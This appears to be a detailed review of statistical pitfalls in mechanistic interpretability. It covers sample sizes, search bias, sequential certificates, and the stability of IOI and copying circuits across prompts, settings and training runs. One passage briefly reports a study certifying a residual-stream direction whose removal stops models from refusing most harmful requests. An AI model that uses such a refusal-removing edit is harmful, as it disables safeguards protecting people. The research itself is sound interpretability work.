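Ten successes in ten prompts can't rule out that an edit fails on a quarter of all prompts. If one of the ten fails, the lower bound on the edit's success rate drops to 61%.

These figures assume independent prompts. Ten fillings of one template are ten samples of names but only one sample of wording. If the edit depends on the wording, for example on how many words separate the two names, it may work on all ten fillings or on none. Survey statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. For *m* fillings of one template,

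effective size = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two fillings of the same template. Ten fillings are worth ten prompts if ρ is 0, about 1.8 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. More fillings barely help. With ρ at 0.5, a thousand fillings of one template are worth just under two independent prompts. If the wording settles the outcome completely, ten successes count as one, and the lower bound is 5%.

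Wording can matter this much in practice. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues learned worked far less often on real film reviews than on their templates. Any other shared word can also make outcomes correlated across prompts, as the object did in the "keys" study.

### Searching and testing on the same prompts

Researchers rarely test a head or layer that they picked in advance. They try many and report the best one, whose score is partly luck. Suppose that replacing the output of any one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads changed the answer on exactly half of all prompts, independently from head to head. The chance that at least one head would score five out of five is

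1 − (1 − 1/32)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 99%

A researcher who reported only that head would quote a lower bound of 55% when the true rate is 50%. With ten prompts, the chance that at least one head gets a perfect score falls to 13%. Real heads don't behave independently, so the exact numbers would differ. Choosing a layer, a position or a scoring rule after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing a head that way, and so does learning a direction by gradient descent, which selects from infinitely many candidates. The remedy is to choose on one set of prompts and test on another that uses different templates and names.

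### Reading a claim off 100 prompts

He and colleagues measured how often such claims go wrong in a setting where they knew the right answer. Their test copies the outputs of a set of heads at the last token from a donor run in which the other name is repeated, and counts a success if the model then prefers the donor's answer. A set "suffices" if it succeeds on more than 90% of pairs. Because they had run every candidate set on the same 2,048 pairs, they knew each set's exact success rate in that population. For GPT-2 small, the best sets scored as follows:

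| Heads replaced, at most | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 98% |

Three heads suffice, and no two do. The three are S-inhibition heads, which fits the published account of the circuit.

He and colleagues then imitated common practice by scoring all candidate sets on a random sample of prompts and using the best score to judge whether any set passed a threshold. They put the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, so the claim that some set passed was false. Averaged over GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture, the sample supported this false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

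Sampling error accounts for much of this. At a true rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.7 with 2,000, and both exceed the half-point gap. Searching makes the problem worse, because only one of the candidates has to score well by chance. The same effect appeared in Pythia-160M, for which He and colleagues collected 855 claims that were false for every set their search had proposed, yet the success rates on the 256 pairs used for the search supported 151 of them.

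When researchers use a 90% threshold to turn the rate into a yes-or-no statement, a drop from 90% to 89.5% raises the circuit size they report from three heads to four, though the difference is unimportant for many other purposes. GPT-2 small's best three heads pass the threshold by only half a point.

### A test that allows early stopping

In place of a single estimate, He and colleagues use a running tally of evidence that they call a certificate. A simplified version for one set of heads starts the tally at 1. After each new prompt pair, the researcher multiplies it by the probability of the result if the set's success rate were 95%, divided by its probability if the rate were 90%:

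- after a success: 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.056
- after a failure: 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5

If the true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the tally doesn't grow on average. If the rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. In both cases, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the tally ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The researcher can therefore check after every prompt and stop at 20 while keeping the risk of a false claim within 5%. An ordinary significance test doesn't permit this repeated checking. The full certificate combines tallies for several possible rates because nobody knows the true rate in advance.

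Searching through many sets requires relatively few extra tests. The researcher averages the tallies of all candidates and stops when the average reaches 20. GPT-2 small has 470 candidate sets of up to three heads from the 14 most influential, so one good set may have to reach 470 × 20 = 9,400 on its own. But tallies grow by multiplication, so in the simplified version, a set with a true rate of 95% needs about 180 tests to reach 20 and only about 550 to reach 9,400. In 3,600 simulated audits of false claims about the six models, no false claim was certified.

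Its cost depends mainly on how close the true rate is to the threshold. For the claim that some set of at most three heads suffices in GPT-2 small, the median number of tests was:

| Distance of the threshold below the best set's rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 4,458 |
| 2 points | 11,080 |
| 1 point | 31,983 |
| 0.5 points | 98,648 |
| 0.25 points | 399,209 |

The evidence a claim needs also depends on its form. Showing that some set of three heads suffices takes one good example, but showing that no smaller set does requires ruling out every smaller set. He et al. used new prompts to check both kinds of claim about how Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 336 heads, recalls capital cities. They needed 100 tests to establish that some three heads suffice, 800 to rule out each head on its own, and 114,148 to rule out all 56,280 pairs.

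Most pairs needed only two tests, because a set that works at least 90% of the time would fail both at most 1% of the time. The researcher doesn't need to correct further for the number of pairs, because if the claim is false, some particular set reaches the threshold, and the researcher reaches the wrong conclusion only by rejecting that set.

Showing that a small set of heads suffices can take more tests than showing that no smaller set does. GPT-2 small has 10,440 sets of one or two heads, so ruling them all out at two tests each would take about 21,000 tests. Certifying that three heads suffice took a median of about 94,000 tests, because the best set passes only narrowly.

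The 5% guarantee applies to new prompts from the same generator, which for IOI has 12 templates. It doesn't extend to a thirteenth.

### IOI outside its template

The procedure proposed for the IOI circuit outputs the name that is not repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on prompts in which both names occur twice. One example inserts "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John giving the drink. The procedure gives no answer here, but GPT-2 small still tends to prefer "Mary", with a reported confidence of about 89%.

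That figure comes from the average logit difference, *D*, of about 2.1, which means odds of roughly 8 to 1. Mary therefore gets about 89% of the probability that the two names share on a prompt with the average *D*. It is not the share of prompts on which the model prefers her, although Nainani and colleagues describe it that way. They also tested prompts that mention Mary three times, and ran the published circuit alone on 200 prompts of each kind:

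| Mentions of the right name | *D*, full model | *D*, circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model because running it alone meant replacing everything outside it with averages. This left only the second "John" supplying information to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit could suppress only John. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". This problem doesn't appear on the original prompts, because only one name repeats in them.

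Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts and found all the original heads again, with connections that overlapped by 92% and 85%. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The reuse of heads supports that conclusion, but the circuit's high scores don't, because the test had removed the difficulty the model faces.

Averaging over prompts can also hide differences between them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt, starting with the components that directly affect the logits. To find out why each attention head attends where it does, they remove the contributions of earlier components along particular directions until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeat the analysis further back. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two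 groups, one for each order of the names, and the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on the wording.

One name mover head appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups but receives different inputs. When the correct name comes second, several heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the name mover head relies on more general cues about structure. Franco and colleagues regard these as distinct mechanisms. Part of the difference may simply be one order signal taking two values, which could explain why the two inputs have a negative cosine similarity. Either way, a test on GPT-2 small needs both name orders, and a test on Pythia-160M needs many wordings.

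In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one kind of IOI prompt also works on another. They varied the number of people, the grammar, and whether the people were identified by names or single letters. For each variant, they found a circuit containing the top 5% of the model's connections. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of variants, and in neither direction for the seventh. Across four tasks and three models, circuits transferred both ways for 43 of 136 pairs. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other.

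A model may use several mechanisms on a mixed set of prompts even when a single circuit has a high faithfulness score on them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task of tracking which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as high as the specialised circuits scored on their own tasks. Most of its connections were also in one or both of those circuits, so the search had apparently merged two mechanisms.

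Rai and colleagues therefore group the prompts before they look for circuits. They score every connection on every prompt, cluster the prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. On a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences, GPT-2 small's prompts formed seven clusters, and no cluster contained prompts from both tasks. The method was less convincing within a single task, where they had to set the number of clusters themselves. Among the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, the cluster circuits clearly separated the variants in four, while circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other pairs, clustering did not consistently do better than random grouping.

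### New samples of the same task

A new sample of prompts for the same task can change the circuit that a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. The average effect of such a connection has a standard error of about 16% of the mean with ten independent prompts and 5% with 100. Many circuit searches use faster approximations, and for one of these the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

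They then repeated the whole search on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about 1 billion parameters. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The averages over models and tasks were:

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Shared connections, if each circuit has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the originals with replacement | 0.56 | 72 |
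| Generate new ones | 0.79 | 88 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 89 |

Resampling changed the circuits most, which is odd because a newly generated dataset should also vary by chance. Resampling repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, which may make a search that keeps only the top connections look less stable than it is.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an index of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The index weights every connection equally, so, as they acknowledge, a circuit with a stable core could fall below 0.8 because of marginal connections. A low index is therefore stronger evidence against a particular circuit diagram than against the claim that, for example, the S-inhibition heads matter.

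### Prompts that the model gets wrong

A small sample of prompts can miss a model's rare failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found that it scored the wrong name above the correct one on 884 of them. Ten random prompts have less than a 9% chance of including one of these errors.

An account of how the model produces its answers should predict its mistakes as well as its successes. Ordinary scores hardly test this, since a circuit that always favoured the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of these prompts while reproducing none of its errors. The published circuits come close to this. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of its errors. Three kinds of automatically discovered circuits reproduced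 between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

Errors tend to have small margins, so a small disturbance can change the answer. This explains only part of the gap, which remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers of similar margin. The choice of ablation also matters. With resample ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%.

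Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts. They restored the outputs of omitted heads at 63 combinations of head and position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts that included 225 errors:

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Agreement on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original plus a constant bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
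| Original plus the selected heads | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the improvement doesn't come just from making the circuit larger or less accurate.

The object influenced many of these mistakes. For the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. In 68 of those, holding the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed removed the correction, so the object affected the choice through heads already in the circuit. A search that averages over thousands of mostly correct prompts can easily miss such a route.

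### When a few prompts are enough

Researchers can explore without a random sample. A researcher might look at five sentences, notice that the answer appears at layer 9 in all of them, and form a hypothesis worth testing. This is a problem only if the researcher also treats those five sentences as the test of the hypothesis.

One prompt can refute a claim about all prompts. If GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" in a sentence that repeats both names, it can't always be choosing by excluding repeated names. Likewise, one four-layer model was enough for Janiak and colleagues to show that direct logit attribution can credit a head whose contribution later heads erase, but they would need a broad sample to say how often this happens.

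Some existence claims are also claims about many prompts. He and colleagues tested whether there was a direction in the residual stream whose removal would stop a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. In the five models that refused most often, 120 to 200 live tests were enough to certify the claim. They needed only one such direction, but they had to test it on many requests, and finding it had taken several thousand generated responses for each model.

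Closely matched prompts can make a small experiment more informative. If two sentences differ only in the order of the names, a researcher can attribute a change in the model's answer to that order with little doubt. However, the comparison doesn't show how common the effect is in other sentences.

### A sampling plan for one claim

Replacing the component along Makelov and colleagues' direction for the order of the names, in the state at "to" after layer 8, made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name on 74.8% of their prompts. Suppose a researcher wants to show that the same edit works on most IOI prompts, including wordings that nobody used to find the direction. A plan could look like this:

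1. *Define the population.* Decide whether it includes longer passages, passive sentences and prompts with three people. The final claim will cover only the kinds of prompt on this list.
2. *Write the templates first.* Ask several people to write 60 of them, and randomly assign 20 to exploration and 40 to the test. Use different names and objects in the two groups.
3. *Make every choice on the 20.* This includes the layer, the direction, the scoring rule and any reason for excluding a prompt.
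4. *Draw one prompt from each of the 40.* Put the right name first in half of them. If GPT-2 small gets an unedited prompt wrong, record this and draw other names for the same template.
5. *Count the prompts on which the edit makes the wrong name's logit higher.* With 40 independent results, 26 successes are enough to put the 95% lower bound above one half. If the true rate is 75%, the experiment has about a 95% chance of reaching 26.
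6. *Run two controls on the same prompts.* A donor with the names in the same order should leave the choice alone, and so should a random vector as long as the real edit.

The researcher has to fix the number 40 in advance or use a certificate. Running ten more fillings of each template would help show whether failures cluster in particular wordings, but the sample would still contain only 40 wordings. The plan also leaves out the model's own errors, which would need a separate test. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, collecting 30 errors would take about 3,400 prompts.

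If the edit succeeded on 30 of the 40 prompts, the lower bound on its success rate would be about 61% for prompts of the listed kinds that GPT-2 small answers correctly without the edit. If all 40 prompts had come from one template, the bound would apply only to that template.

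## Repeating the analysis with other settings and other trained models

A test on new prompts still uses the same method and the same model. A researcher searching for the circuit behind IOI has to choose an ablation, a metric, a size limit and a search procedure, and another competent researcher might choose differently. Both would probably study only one trained network, although retraining the same architecture can produce a different circuit.

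### Thousands of analyses of one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the researcher's choices matter. In a preregistered analysis, Mahale searched for GPT-2 small's IOI circuit under combinations of seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the altered prompts used for ablation, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed, which selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One search objective crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

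A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size class. Two analyses chosen at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. They disagreed about location as well as size, since 47.9% of the circuits were mainly in early layers and 43.6% in late layers.

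Standardising the evaluation metric reduced the disagreement more than standardising any other single choice, but still left it at 59.4%. Standardising the random seed lowered it only to 73.1%, so repeating a search with new seeds tests very little of this variation.

### How much of the disagreement comes from size

The circuits contained between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored everything but location, disagreement fell to 27%. The results for individual sizes, using the full statements, show what lies behind that average:

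| Connections in circuit | Analyses | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections never disagreed with others of their size. Excluding them raises the disagreement between circuits of equal size to about 45%. The agreement among these large circuits is uninformative. The published counts imply that the program labelled all the 10,000-connection circuits "early", and these make up 57% of the "early" results. A circuit of that size has almost a third of the model's connections and probably includes nearly every head and MLP, so its label is little evidence of where the model does the task.

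Averaged over pairs of equal size, random circuits disagreed 42% of the time and discovered ones 27%, so the searches did find some real structure. That advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 connections. Larger random circuits agree because they include almost every component.

Circuit size also affects the overlap between circuits. The median Jaccard index was only 0.04, but a 10-connection circuit and a 10,000-connection circuit can't have an index above 0.001, and such pairs make up 18% of the total.

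### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Two circuits can look different even if the model has only one mechanism, because a search may choose arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The prompt is a list of random words of the form A B C D … A B C, and the right continuation is D. In each of four conditions, all the words came from one frequency range in the training data, and a fifth condition sampled words according to their frequency. They extracted 75 circuits, using three samples per condition and five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

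Circuits from different frequency ranges differed considerably, especially in the largest model, where their average Jaccard index was 0.37. Circuits from the same range differed almost as much, with an index of 0.39. Only 21% to 27% of the largest model's connections appeared in all three extractions from one range.

The differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Connections found in only one condition also improved accuracy in the other conditions, by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

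One experiment tested whether the method could detect separate mechanisms. It used small transformers trained on two rules, where the first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The circuits transferred almost perfectly to new samples of the same rule, but connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

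This control is limited because the two rules require different answers. Two separate mechanisms that both copied correctly would transfer to each other's prompts and pass the test. The shared core is stronger evidence for a single mechanism, since largely the same connections suffice in every condition. Swapping hidden states at the last position adds less evidence. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor at least 94% of the time, but in two of them the best layer was the last one, where such a swap shows little.

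### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Mahale considered the possibility that the GPT-2 circuits were also interchangeable, and compared which prompts each one answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt came out right or wrong 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why their conclusions do:

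| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prefer the right name to the wrong one | Rank the copied word above all other tokens |
| Main variation | Search and evaluation settings | Word frequency and sample of prompts |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, depending on size | 88% to 96% on average in the four larger models |
| Main measure of function | Agreement beyond chance on individual prompts | Accuracy in other conditions |

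The range of accuracies matters most. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten connections, and the smallest circuits choose the right name about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Circuits that perform at chance will have a κ near zero whatever mechanism the full model uses. But chance performance doesn't explain the low κ of large circuits, which stayed below 0.05 even as accuracy reached 95%. These circuits made few errors, on different prompts.

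The measures of function aren't directly comparable either. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of individual examples. That sounds much higher than 60%, but two circuits that are each right 92% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on

0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 85%

of examples. The average accuracies in the four models imply chance agreement of 79% to 92%, almost the same as the observed range. The Pythia circuits could therefore also have a κ close to zero. The evidence that they are interchangeable comes from transfer and the shared core, not from agreement on individual examples.

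The tasks may also differ in how many mechanisms they involve. Copying follows one narrow rule, while IOI prompts vary in grammar and in the order of the names. In all three models they studied, Rai and colleagues found pairs of IOI variants whose circuits failed on each other's prompts. Some of the variation among IOI circuits may therefore reflect real differences in mechanism.

### An experiment that could decide

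A decisive experiment would run both tasks on the same models and vary the settings and the prompts separately:

1. *Search for circuits* for IOI and copying in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. First vary the search settings with the prompts fixed, then the prompts with the settings fixed.
2. *Keep only circuits that work*, for example those with at least 90% of the full model's accuracy, and compare circuits of similar size.
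3. *Score them on the same new prompts* under the same ablation. Verdicts on different prompts would be unrelated even for identical circuits.
4. *Compare margins as well as verdicts*, using the logit difference between the right answer and a fixed alternative, and include prompts that the full model gets wrong.
5. *Patch the IOI circuits* with a state from the prompt about Anna and Tom, to see whether each circuit passes on the order of the names or a name itself.

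If the searches choose among interchangeable connections, the margins should increase and decrease together and the patches should have the same effects. If the settings select different mechanisms, the margins and patch effects should differ even between accurate circuits of the same size. Differences only on indirect object identification (IOI) would suggest that the task explains them.

Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the IOI study on Pythia-160M. The study will test whether the disagreement is specific to GPT-2 small, but because it uses only one task, it can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the settings.

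### Circuits found by looking for alternatives

Researchers can also search for different circuits deliberately. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each produced the right name on every prompt when everything outside it was set to zero. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

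Chen and colleagues argue that these are alternative mechanisms, all active when the model runs normally. Their ablation gives a reason to doubt this. After they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. The second circuit can do the task when everything else is switched off, but it couldn't do it in the rest of the model without the 96 connections it shares with the first circuit.

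They also found a circuit with three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of two that make the name they attend to less likely. The circuit gives the head the content to copy but no information about which positions to attend to, so the head should weight every position equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's logit more. This explanation is an inference from the wiring, but if it is right, the circuit relies on how often each name appears and skips most of the steps in the published account.

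The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the output they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used another search method to compare two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

In a very small network, researchers can examine every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that could each solve the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a system of logic gates. When they repeated the experiment with networks of different widths, the median number of explanations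 rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five.

Exclusive-or has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so it constrains an explanation far less than language does. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears. They also suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control the model. Success at prediction or control is not enough, however, to show that the decision happens at one particular place.

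Some circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three searches for a circuit that handles animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The searches used different seeds and subsets of the data, and the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1.0 and the same faithfulness. All three used the same method, so they don't show that another method would find the same circuit. But in GPT-2, other connections could not easily replace the 20 top-ranked ones. Removing those 20 lowered faithfulness to 0.014, while removing the most damaging group of 20 from the next 180 left it at 0.712.

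### Training the same architecture again

Even a circuit that every method finds may be specific to one trained model. He and colleagues used their test of which heads are enough to carry the answer to compare GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two, though all six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate on IOI. The five models were trained with the same recipe but different seeds, so their difference from GPT-2 small may be due to the recipe as well as chance.

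Pythia-160M gives a cleaner comparison, because its ten training runs differ only in their random seed:

| Smallest sufficient set of heads found | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate. The success rates behind these counts differ greatly between runs. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. A strict threshold can exaggerate such differences when the results are reported as counts.

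The circuit can also change within one training run, so a claim about which heads carry the answer can depend on the checkpoint. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set of heads changed size 12 times, ranging from one head to five.

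These counts don't show whether the runs use different algorithms, because five heads in one run may share a job that a single head does in another. The donor prompts from He and colleagues also reuse the base prompt's names, so they can't be used to tell a copied name from a copied pointer.

### What "the same mechanism" could mean

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes on which mechanisms in two models might correspond. For the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, they could mean the following:

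| Axis | What would match in the other model |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some heads steer later heads away from the repeated name |
| Positional | These heads are at a similar depth |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | They read from heads that detect repetition and feed heads that copy names |
| Configurational | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry |

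Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum requirement and treats the others as additional evidence. A head's number within its layer is not on the list because the architecture gives it no meaning. Even if another model works the same way as GPT-2 small, there is no reason to expect its head 7 in layer 10 to have the same role.

Trott tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In every size, strong previous-token attention developed around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of text. The layer was less consistent across runs. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, these heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached stronger previous-token attention.

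The runs therefore matched better on the developmental axis than on the positional one. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect predictions. The copying circuits provide some evidence about function, because previous-token heads were more common than expected in the core that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in all five conditions.

### From GPT-2 small to larger models

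Results from GPT-2 small are most useful for larger models as hypotheses about function, such as the roles proposed for the heads in the IOI circuit. Tigges and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Bayat Makou and colleagues, tracked how Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters performed IOI during training. The algorithm stayed stable although individual components changed. This supports functional correspondence within one model family, but researchers still need to run interventions on each new model.

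The number of attention heads a task needs in GPT-2 small is a poor guide to the number it needs in a larger model, and size alone doesn't predict it. He et al. tested how three models from one family recall capital cities, which all three did with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each needed three.

The effect of prompt wording may not hold in other models either. Wording affects the prompt-specific circuits of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M differently, even though the two models are similar in size.

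Mahale's 73.2% also doesn't estimate how often analyses of larger models would disagree. Larger models have more components and so more possible circuits to report, but Mahale notes that it isn't obvious whether size would increase or decrease disagreement. Researchers still need to check for it. If changing the metric can move the reported circuit from early to late layers in GPT-2 small, a single analysis of a larger model can't rule out the same problem.
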